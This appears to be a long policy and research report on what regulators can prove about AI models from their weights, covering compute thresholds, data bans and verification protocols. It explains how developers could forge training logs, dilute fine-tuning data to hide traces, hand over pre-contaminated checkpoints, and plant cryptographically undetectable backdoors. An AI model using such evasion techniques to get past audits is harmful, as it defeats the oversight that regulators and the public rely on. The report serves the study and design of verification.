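Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they consider its verification too weak. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on their compute allocation. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that independent evaluators would verify these reports, but Lifland and colleagues note that verification would be mandatory only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts.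 Until then the regulator could not audit developers. Each developer could also choose how to count its operations, and might pick the method that gave the lowest research share.

SB 27 would also impose a waiting period. For a set time after last changing a large model's weights, a developer could serve the model to customers, continue training it or use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. The weights would be the same whether the developer used the model to look for security flaws or to design its successor. Models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or less would be exempt, so a regulator might also have to check the training compute of any model that a developer claimed was exempt.

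According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a companion bill, AB 1, would amend SB 53 to lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP and place evaluators inside companies. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, but would not have endorsed one like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively.

### What a regulator would have to prove

The table below lists the main facts a regulator would have to establish under each rule. "Yes" in the last column means the weights determine the fact, even if nobody yet has a method for reading it from them. The answers about training data and compute are the least certain, because they depend on how far different training histories can lead to the same weights.

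| Rule | Status, early December 2026 | Fact to prove | Kind of fact | Could the weights record it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | In force | Number of parameters | Finished model | Yes |
| EU technical documentation | In force | Data sources, design choices, compute and energy | Training history | Perhaps traces of the data |
| EU training summary | In force | Main sources of training data and amount taken from each | Training history | Perhaps traces of some sources, but not a full list |
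| EU systemic-risk presumption | In force | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training history | The parameter count, but not directly the token count |
| EU nudification ban | In force since 2 December 2026 | What the system can produce, and what it is for | Finished model and wider activity | The model's capability, but not outside filters or marketing |
| EU Article 13 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Whether deployers can interpret outputs and have proper instructions | Finished system and its documents | Partly |
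| California SB 53, coverage | In force | Compute of at least 10²⁶ FLOP; revenue for the stricter duties | Training history and wider activity | The parameter count, but not revenue |
| California SB 53, duties | In force | Whether the developer followed its framework and reported incidents | Mostly wider activity | Only for promises about the model itself |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | As for SB 53, with faster incident reports | Mostly wider activity | As for SB 53 |
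| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Whether a model is dangerous | Finished model | Yes, for dangerous capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Whether a model is fit for release, and whether the developer waited for approval | Finished model and wider activity | Only capabilities relevant to fitness |
| SAFE AI Act, safety standards | Discussion draft | Whether a model meets the standards | Finished model | Yes, for standards on capabilities |
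| SAFE AI Act, limits on development | Discussion draft | Growth in capabilities, inputs used and human oversight | All three kinds | Only the capabilities of each model examined |
| California SB 27, compute shares | Bill | Share of compute used for frontier research or safety | Wider activity | No |
| California SB 27, waiting period | Bill | When the weights last changed, and how the developer used the model | Training history and wider activity | No |

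## Theory: what a model's weights can prove about its training

An inspector can learn a model's training history from its weights only if different histories lead to different weights. But different histories often lead to the same weights, as a very small model shows.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. Training reduces the squared error, ½(wx − y)². The gradient, the rate at which this error changes as w changes, is (wx − y)x. If w starts at 0, the gradient is −xy. A record with x = 1 and y = 6 gives a gradient of −6, and so does a record with x = 2 and y = 3. Each training step subtracts the gradient multiplied by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, one step on either record moves w from 0 to 0.6. Someone who sees only the final weight can't tell which record the developer used.

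In a model with billions of weights, a substitute record would have to match billions of gradient values at once. But developers usually train on batches of records and average their gradients, which makes close matches easier to find.

### Forged training logs

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned this observation into a formal result. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example after a person invokes the "right to be forgotten" in the EU's data protection law. The most thorough method is to retrain the model without the data, but this is expensive, so a developer might falsely claim to have done it.

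A verifier could ask for a training log, which contains saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the batch of records used between each checkpoint and the next. The verifier repeats a step by calculating

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η × (average gradient of the batch)

where wₜ is the current checkpoint and η is the step size. The result should match the next checkpoint. Because of rounding, it may not match exactly, so the verifier accepts any difference smaller than a tolerance, ε.

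To forge the log, the developer finds each batch that contains the unwanted record and replaces it with a batch that lacks the record but has almost the same average gradient. The checkpoints, including the final weights, stay the same. The developer then has two logs for one model, one with the record and one without, and both pass the check.

The proof that such batches exist relies on averaging. If the gradients of single records have a total variance of σ², the average over b independent records has a variance of σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that this average lies ε or more from its expected value is at most σ²/(bε²). For example, if σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, the chance is at most 1%. The average gradients of two such batches will then both be within ε of the expected value, and so within 2ε of each other, at least 98% of the time. Larger batches tend to have closer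 averages, which makes it easier to swap one for another.

The theorem assumes that all records come independently from the same distribution, that the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new records, and that the tolerance is above zero. Under these conditions, almost any dataset is part of a larger one that the developer could replace with a dataset sharing none of its records.

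Thudi and colleagues tested forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They replaced batches of 1,000 images that contained a particular image with batches that did not, and the resulting weights differed by only about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the substitutes from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴. They concluded that neither the weights nor the log can prove that a developer left a record out, and that auditors should instead check how the developer trained the model.

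This result applies most directly to single records, such as one news article among millions of similar ones, and less directly to a ban on a whole category of data. To hide training on viral gene sequences, a developer would need permitted data that produced almost the same gradients. The theorem does not guarantee that such data exists, because it assumes that the substitutes come from the same distribution as the originals.

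### Can a verifier detect forgery?

A developer could also use forging to deny an accusation. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a model owner accused of training on a particular record. The owner could respond with a forged log that omits the record.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether existing forgeries would fool a careful verifier. They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the training steps to see how much honest results varied. At standard 32-bit precision, honest results differed by at most about 10⁻⁶. Forging every record in a batch produced differences at least 10,000 times larger, which a verifier could easily spot.

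Forging a single record in a batch was harder to detect. The resulting differences ranged from about the same size as honest ones to nearly 100,000 times larger. The two were closest in size with bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers often use for large models. But training usually passes over the data several times, so the developer has to forge the record each time it appears, and one poor forgery could reveal the fraud.

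The verifier also has to choose the tolerance. For the digit network, repeating a step on the same type of chip gave differences of about 10⁻⁸, while switching to another type gave differences of up to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest developer who had used different chips. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would accept only an exact match, and proved that existing forging methods cannot produce one. But an honest developer can reproduce its results exactly only if the original hardware and software are still available.

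A better forging method might find a perfect match. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues express the search as a set of linear equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. Most would not be valid records. In an image, for example, pixel values must lie between 0 and 255. They conjecture, but have not proved, that finding a valid solution is computationally infeasible.

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) calculated how rare successful substitutes are. Under certain conditions, the volume of the set of records that match a gradient to within ε shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d = 10 and r = 2, a tolerance ten times stricter makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need very unusual records, which statistical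 tests could detect.

That conclusion applies to close matches. Thudi and colleagues forged their records with ordinary digit images, so a search for unusual records would probably have missed the forgeries. A verifier would have had to notice the size of the mismatch instead.

All these detection methods require the developer to hand over its log or the batches it claims to have used, so an inspector who has only the weights cannot use them.

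### Reconstructing the data from the weights

Without a log, an inspector could try to work backwards from the weights to the data. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, studied this problem for small networks that sort inputs into two classes. When developers train some such networks for long enough, the weights θ come to satisfy, up to an overall scale,

θ = Σ λᵢ ∇θ[yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ)]

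Here xᵢ is a training record, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), Φ is the network's output, λᵢ is how much the record counts, and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to the weights. An earlier attack by Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images by searching for records that satisfy this equation.

Refael and colleagues proved that the true training set is not the only solution to the equation. They could replace one record with two copies shifted in opposite directions, provided that the same neurons responded and the class stayed the same. In some cases, the copies could be arbitrarily far from the original. Suppose the corner pixels of every training image are zero. The network's weights on those pixels are then also zero, so changing the corners does not affect which neurons respond. Someone could replace one image with two copies, adding a large value to the corner pixels in one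 and subtracting the same value in the other. The two changes cancel out, so the new set satisfies the equation however large the value is.

The attack succeeded because the attacker started with some knowledge of the data, such as the range of possible pixel values. When Refael and colleagues weakened this knowledge in experiments, the reconstructions were further from the real images. Their proofs cover only this attack on two-layer networks, but they suggest that an inspector would do better to start with a specific suspicion, such as that the developer trained on a particular viral genome, than to ask what the developer trained on.

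### Estimating compute from a finished model

By the formula C = 6ND, the training compute of a model with 70 billion parameters (N) and 15 trillion training tokens (D) is roughly

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If the developer continues training to 24 trillion tokens, the total rises to about 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model crosses the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, at about 23.8 trillion tokens. Both files contain 70 billion weights, so an inspector who counts them learns the number of parameters (N) but not the number of training tokens (D).

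The longer-trained version should perform slightly better, and the inspector could try to estimate D from the improvement. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's size and training to its performance. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, or average prediction error, on text the model has not seen. E is the error that no amount of training would remove. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow. If the inspector knows L, N and the constants, the only unknown is D.

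In practice, the estimate is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.80, the data term is 0.08 at 15 trillion tokens, and β is 0.3. At 24 trillion tokens, the data term falls to about 0.07, and the total loss falls from 1.88 to 1.87. The inspector would have to predict the loss to within about half a percent to tell the two versions apart. The constants also depend on the model's design and data, and researchers normally find them by training a series of models on known numbers of tokens.

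Several common practices make the estimate less reliable:

- **Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model may then perform as if it had seen many more tokens. An estimate based on performance could then be far above the EU's legal total, which leaves out the larger model's training.
- **Synthetic data.** Private samples that a developer generates and then discards count towards the EU total, although they never affect the weights. The European Commission's *Training compute of general-purpose AI models* (2025), an annex to its guidelines, exempts samples that are publicly accessible. Two identical models could therefore have different legal totals.
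- **Reinforcement learning.** A model can learn from its own attempts at a task, and generating those attempts may cost far more than the training steps that follow. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, over 500 times as much as training on it.
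- **Better algorithms.** *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that improved algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP could match one from 18 months earlier that had used four times as much, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who relied on the older model for comparison would place the newer one on the wrong side of the threshold.

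An inspector with a complete copy of the dataset would still need to know how many times the developer used it to calculate training compute, because D counts every repetition. The developer of one model in the European Commission's annex, which has 2.6 billion parameters, trained it on a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times. An inspector who assumed a single pass would calculate about 10²¹ FLOP instead of the correct 1.5 × 10²³.

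Erben and colleagues, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, still see a use for estimates based on performance. If a model performs unusually well for its declared compute, the regulator could investigate further. This might expose a developer that had declared a hundredth of the true amount, but probably not a gap as small as the factor of 1.6 between the two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model.

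Erben and colleagues also recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware and one based on parameters and tokens. In 23 models, these estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a violation. A developer just over the threshold could claim to be under it and still pass this check. The check also relies on the developer's records.

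Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, which neither version of the model would reach. According to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026. A higher threshold would cover fewer models, but inspectors would have the same difficulty with any model close to it.

### Why weights cannot show a compute ratio

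A better scaling law might improve estimates of a model's training compute, but no advance in interpretability could recover a developer's compute ratio from the weights, because the weights do not determine that ratio.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have 100 units of compute in a quarter. Each uses 10 units to train a model, with the same code, data, random numbers and type of chip, and the two models come out identical. Each uses another 40 units to serve customers. Of the remaining 50 units, A puts 20 into safety research and 30 into capability research, while B puts 1 into safety research and 49 into capability research.

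If the law requires developers to use at least 20% of their compute for safety, A complies and B does not. A method that calculated the safety share from the weights would have to return 20% for A's model and 1% for B's. But the models are identical, so it must return the same answer for both.

In reality, two developers are unlikely to release identical models, and A's research might make its model safer. But a safer model would still be weak evidence about spending. Developer B could copy safety methods A had published, and A's own experiments might fail or concern models it had not yet built. Examining every model B owned would not reveal its spending either, because B could have deleted the results of its experiments, and serving customers does not change the weights.

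A regulator could occasionally use a model to show that a developer's report was false. Suppose a developer reported using 10²⁴ FLOP in total, then released a model that nobody could have trained with less than 10²⁵. To prove the report false, the regulator would need a reliable estimate of the minimum compute required to train the model, and better algorithms keep lowering that minimum. Even then, the regulator would know only that the total was wrong, not how much compute the developer had used for safety.

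Checking the ratio requires evidence about the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which data centres record what their chips do and a verifier repeats some of the declared work. Under a limit on large training runs, the data centre must then show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test can find

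A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, but an inspector may be unable to work out from them whether the model contains a forbidden behaviour. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to find them in general.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some hidden behaviour is undetectable in this sense. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company secretly adds a backdoor. Anyone with the key can get a loan application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount. On ordinary applications, the model works as well as the bank expects.

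"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition therefore covers any practical interpretability method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

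When the inspector has only black-box access, the result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box version only for certain simple models, including a type of network with one hidden layer. The backdoor in these models remains undetectable even if the inspector has all the weights and the training data.

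Both results assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers rely on similar unproven assumptions. The white-box result does not cover large language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it extends to other popular training methods. It also does not imply that most backdoors are undetectable. A developer could hide one badly, and a dangerous behaviour that a model picked up by accident would not be cryptographically hidden.

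However, the theorem rules out a general method for certifying that models contain no hidden behaviour. Such a method would have to work on the simple networks too, where it would fail if the assumptions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about robustness, a model's ability to withstand small changes to its input. A dishonest developer could produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input would make it give the wrong answer.

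A complete list of the training data would not expose these white-box backdoors, because the dishonest company can use exactly the data and algorithm that the bank specified and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. The bank could prevent this by supplying those numbers itself and having the company prove that it ran the algorithm correctly. Producing the proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself. This remedy also requires the bank to specify the whole training procedure, which it may be unable to do if it hired the company for its expertise.

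### Evidence that a violation occurred

An inspector may still be able to prove that a developer broke a rule. If a model can reproduce a long passage from a banned document, and the passage appears nowhere else, the developer almost certainly trained the model on that document or on text derived from it.

Membership inference methods estimate whether a record was in a model's training data, often from how well the model predicts it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these methods do not amount to proof. A convincing accusation needs a known false-alarm rate, which is how often the method would flag the record if the developer had not used it. Measuring that rate would require training versions of the model without the record, which is too expensive for a large model.

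Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder kinds of evidence. One is to extract the data from the model, as with the recited passage. The other two are watermarks and canaries, which the data's owner must add before training. Canaries are unusual strings of text planted for later detection. Suppose the owner picks one string at random from 1,000 similar ones, publishes it with the data and keeps the rest secret. If the model was not trained on the data, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one it predicts best. The owner can calculate this false-alarm rate without retraining a model.

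A regulator could use canaries to help enforce a ban on a known dataset, if the dataset's maintainers agreed to plant them. Failing to detect a canary would not clear the developer, who might have removed it or trained on too few copies for the model to learn it.

A developer needs evidence from the training process as well as the weights to show that it did not use a record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a system, designed to resist forged batches, that uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a developer has unlearned data. These proofs let the developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof covers only the training run that the developer declares, so a regulator would need other evidence to rule out a second, secret run.

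## Experiments on recovering training data from model internals

Researchers use models whose training data they already know to test how much of a model's training history an inspector can recover. The best results so far come from fine-tuned models, when the inspector can compare the model with an earlier version.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models that researchers had fine-tuned for a single narrow purpose. They tried to work out that purpose without looking at the fine-tuning data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, is a form of model diffing with three steps:

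1. **Average the difference.** They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through the model from before fine-tuning and the model from after it. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the earlier model's middle-layer activations from the later model's, then averaged the result over all the texts. This gives five lists of numbers, one per token position.
2. **Translate it into words.** With a tool called Patchscope, they inserted each averaged difference into the model as it processed a prompt in which every word is followed by a copy of itself. The model continued the pattern by predicting words close in meaning to whatever they had inserted.
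3. **Steer the model with it.** They added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 everyday requests. They made the addition as large as they could without the answers becoming incoherent.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling your risk and buying high-growth stocks.

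The experiments covered 33 models fine-tuned from 7 base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about how to bake a cake, from invented documents. Six had learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had been trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had trained only on number sequences generated by another model, which passed on a liking for cats. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

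To see whether these clues would help an investigator, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents got no internal evidence but could send up to 50 prompts. A separate language model, given the right answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 roughly meant that the agent had identified the broad topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

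| Evidence available to the agent | Found the broad objective (2 or more) | Found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

With the activation differences, the agent was more than twice as likely to name the broad objective and about 30 times as likely to find the details, but it still missed the details for most of the models. This accuracy might be enough to enforce a ban on a whole subject, such as virology, but not on one virology dataset.

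### How ordinary data hides the signal

Minder and colleagues think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by developing a bias towards cakes that is present whatever text it processes. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that carries the bias with the same part of the earlier model's activations. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

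If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the signal. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents weakened the signal substantially. With 40,000, none of the agents averaged a grade above 2. With 80,000, the steered answers resembled the fine-tuning data about as little as normal answers did.

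Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, markedly so in one small Llama model but much less in the other two models. Minder and colleagues tried mixing to make their test models more realistic, but a developer could do the same to hide banned data. Doubling or tripling a fine-tuning dataset takes little compute compared with pre-training.

Honest developers may also hide the signal unintentionally. Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace when they compared three base models with their chat versions, which developers fine-tune on many kinds of conversation. Three models adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images had clearer but still faint traces, and the agent could sometimes describe the purpose of the fine-tuning.

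These results support using interpretability to detect a narrow, recent and undisguised round of fine-tuning. They give much less support for using it to enforce a ban on certain data in pre-training, where a few million tokens of viral gene sequences might be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text.

### Inspecting a model without the earlier version

A regulator may not have the model from just before the suspected fine-tuning, but an earlier version might be enough. Minder and colleagues repeated the test on ten models that had learned false facts, this time comparing each with its original base model, from before chat training. The difference therefore also included everything the model had learned in chat training. The signal was weaker, but the agent's grades were not significantly different.

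If a company had fine-tuned a public model, a regulator could therefore download the public version and compare the two. If the company had trained its own model from scratch, the regulator would have to ask it for an earlier checkpoint. A dishonest company could provide a checkpoint that had already been trained on the banned data. Both models would then contain the data's effect, so subtracting one from the other would remove it.

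The method usually fails without an earlier model to compare against, because the fine-tuned model's own activations generally gave far fewer relevant words than the differences between the two models' activations. The exception was a one-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers had fine-tuned it by updating all its weights, instead of adding a small set of new ones as they usually did, and its bias was so strong that they could read relevant words from its activations alone.

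### Approximating the training data

The Activation Difference Lens reveals a topic. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find actual documents. They too compared the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, with the weights afterwards, θ_f. Their method, SELECT, searches a large collection of public text for documents that would have pushed the weights in the same direction. It scores each document x by

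g(x) · (θ_f − θ₀)

where g(x) is the change that training on x would make to the original weights. The score is high when this change points the same way as the actual one. Choosing only the highest scorers gives many near-duplicates, so SELECT builds up a set one document at a time, looking for documents whose combined effect matches. To save computing power, it uses only the model's last layer.

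In one experiment, Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, to sort news stories into four categories. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which came from the real training set, and the fine-tuned model labelled them. A new model trained on these passages sorted 80% of test stories correctly, compared with 65% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. On a task with 14 categories, the figures were 60%, 40% and 88%.

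The passages SELECT chose had a similar effect in training to the real data but did not closely resemble it. On a measure of the difference in meaning between two sets of texts, SELECT's passages were 1.07 from the real data and random passages were 1.11. When Morris and colleagues substituted genuine training examples, the distance fell to about 0.69. For two Llama models fine-tuned on web text, the selected and random documents were almost equally far from the real data, although the selected ones were much better for training.

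If SELECT picks a document, an inspector cannot conclude that the developer trained on it, because different data can push the weights in the same direction. A developer can forge a training log for the same reason.

As the share of real training data in the pool rose, the documents SELECT chose became more like the true training set. A regulator with a copy of a banned dataset could add it to a pool of similar permitted text and see whether SELECT favoured it. To use the result as evidence, the regulator would need to know how often SELECT favours the dataset when a developer has not used it. Morris and colleagues assumed that the investigator knows the training method and the number of steps, and they tested SELECT only on fine-tuning.

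### Testing for a particular record

In an early study, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) exploited the fact that a model often responds differently to records it was trained on. They trained a second model to recognise the difference. The attack worked with black-box access on some classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and they also tested it on hospital discharge records.

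In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these attacks often flag records that the model has never seen but that closely resemble a training record. They imagine an auditor who presents a positive result to a judge. The accused company could discredit the auditor by running the same test on similar records it had not used and showing that many of them also came up positive. Rezaei and Liu conclude that the attacks can identify the group of records a model has memorised, but not which records in that group it trained on.

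This is less of a problem for a ban on a whole category of data, because using anything in the category would be a violation. It is still a problem near the edge of the category. If a law banned the genomes of dangerous viruses but allowed those of their harmless relatives, a developer that had used only the harmless ones might fail the test.

The method's false-alarm rate is also hard to measure, because doing so requires retraining the model without the record. This is expensive, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an outsider cannot do it exactly without knowing what else was in the training set. Interpretability has the same problem, because an inspector who finds an internal feature that responds to a banned text would still need to know how often such features appear in models that were not trained on it.

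### Testing whether one model comes from another

Inspectors can be more confident when testing whether a developer built its model from someone else's weights, because they can calculate the test's false-alarm rate without retraining anything, as Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) showed in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

Zhu and colleagues' test relies on the arbitrary numbering of a network's hidden units. If two developers start from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in the other. If one developer fine-tuned the other's model, most units will still resemble the unit with the same number in the other model. The test pairs each unit in the first model with the most similar unit in the second, then measures how often the numbers match. Because every numbering is equally likely for independent models, they can calculate exactly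 how likely a given level of agreement would be by chance.

Researchers ran a test for related models on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One pair included a mathematics model that its developers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2.

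A developer could defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which does not change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that lines up the units before comparing them. It no longer gives an exact false-alarm rate, but its scores on 141 pairs of independently trained models were consistent with one. It also detected related models after the researchers retrained entire layers from scratch, and it could identify which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had reused in a smaller one.

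*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for whether one model was copied from another when the suspected copy's weights are private. The tests use the order of the original model's training data. The original's developer has to supply that data, and the tests need either a lot of text from the suspected copy or several retrained models.

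Lineage tests could help enforce a licence that forbids reusing a model's weights, or show that a company had built on stolen ones. But Zhu and colleagues' tests do not detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs. The new model starts from its own random weights, so it counts as independent under their definition.

### Detecting distillation

Verifying compliance with a ban on distillation requires a different test. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that it is quite difficult to tell from a finished model alone whether it learned from a teacher. It is easier with an earlier version of the same model, because an investigator can then measure how much more the later version favours each candidate teacher's outputs, using only black-box access. In real cases the answer may be ambiguous, because the candidate teachers may have learned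 from one another.

Some methods try to work without the earlier version. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights, but not the teacher's weights or the training data. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) uses the internal structure of mixture-of-experts models, comparing which parts of the teacher and student handle which subjects. If investigators cannot see inside the two models, they train a stand-in to imitate each one and compare the stand-ins.

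These tests also need a known false-alarm rate. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, estimated one by training one group of small models on a teacher model's reasoning and another only on reference answers. They then measured how well a suspect model predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which group it resembled. At a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, the test caught every distilled model. However, they used only one teacher, with 7 billion parameters, and suspects with 3 billion. The models in the second group had not learned from any model's reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the test would wrongly flag a model distilled from a different teacher.

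The teacher's owner can make detection easier by marking the teacher's text in advance. In the scheme that *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) builds on, the owner uses a secret key to select some tokens, and the teacher chooses them slightly more often than it otherwise would. A student trained on the teacher's text also chooses those tokens more often, though the effect is weaker. A model that never saw the text should choose them no more often than chance predicts, so the owner can calculate the false-alarm rate, as with canaries. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a version that needs only black-box access to the student.

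### Checking a declared dataset

None of these methods can show that a developer left banned data out. To establish that, an inspector could check that the developer's full list of training data is accurate. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) call such a procedure a "proof of training data" in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The procedure builds on a wider plan for monitoring computing power that Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

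The developer gives the inspector a training log with checkpoints, plus the training code and settings. The inspector could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues propose checks that need less computing power.

**Fixing the starting point and the data order.** Before training, the developer computes a seed, s, from the dataset:

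s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable code, and ∘ means joining the codes together. The documents are d₁ to dₐ, and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document produces a completely different order. The developer therefore cannot choose convenient substitutes for banned documents after training. This restriction would defeat the known ways of forging a log.

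**Checking what the model has just memorised.** Models briefly overfit to the documents they have most recently seen. The inspector measures

M = (average loss on held-out text) − (loss on document d)

A higher M means the model predicts the document unusually well. M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then slowly fall. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped some of the declared data, the jump will be missing or too small. The inspector can test every part of the run using 1% of the documents.

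The inspector looks for suspicious segments of training, where the weights moved unusually far from one checkpoint to the next. The inspector then retrains the model from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.

Choi and colleagues tested these checks on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion training tokens, and on public models of up to one billion parameters. They simulated a developer that joined two training runs, invented checkpoints in between, or left out as little as 5% of a segment's data. The checks detected all three deceptions. The seed and memorisation checks used 1.3% as much computing power as the original training, not counting any segments the inspector retrains.

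Undeclared additions matter most for a data ban, but they are harder to catch. The memorisation check cannot find them because the inspector does not know which documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspiciously large amount and retraining exposed the difference. But they acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments without being caught. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer does not know the training data in advance.

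### Newer protocols

Several later systems try to catch undeclared data by repeating randomly chosen training steps. If the inspector repeats each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an inspector repeats 1% of the training steps, the chance of catching at least one false step is 63% when there are 100 false steps, 99% when there are 500, and less than 10% when there are 10. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, 10 steps processed about 5 million tokens, so a developer that fit its banned data into 10 steps would probably escape detection. Repeating 10% of the steps would raise the chance of catching that developer to 65%.

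*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) applies this approach to entire training runs. At each step, the software records a compact fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the data and a hash of the algorithm's other working numbers. It adds these to a signed chain of records that the developer cannot later edit, and repeats a randomly chosen 1% of steps. If the developer alters the weights between steps, the next fingerprint should not match.

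They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system reliably caught undeclared additions to the training data that Choi and colleagues' memorisation check missed. If an attacker added enough data to poison a model, the system was nearly certain to detect it. However, the experiment spread the additions evenly through the run, which makes them easier to catch than the same amount packed into a few steps.

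A verifier with access to the training data can also use the record to check that a particular document was absent. The record uses hashes, so it can match only exact fragments, and a developer might avoid a match by writing a gene sequence in a different format.

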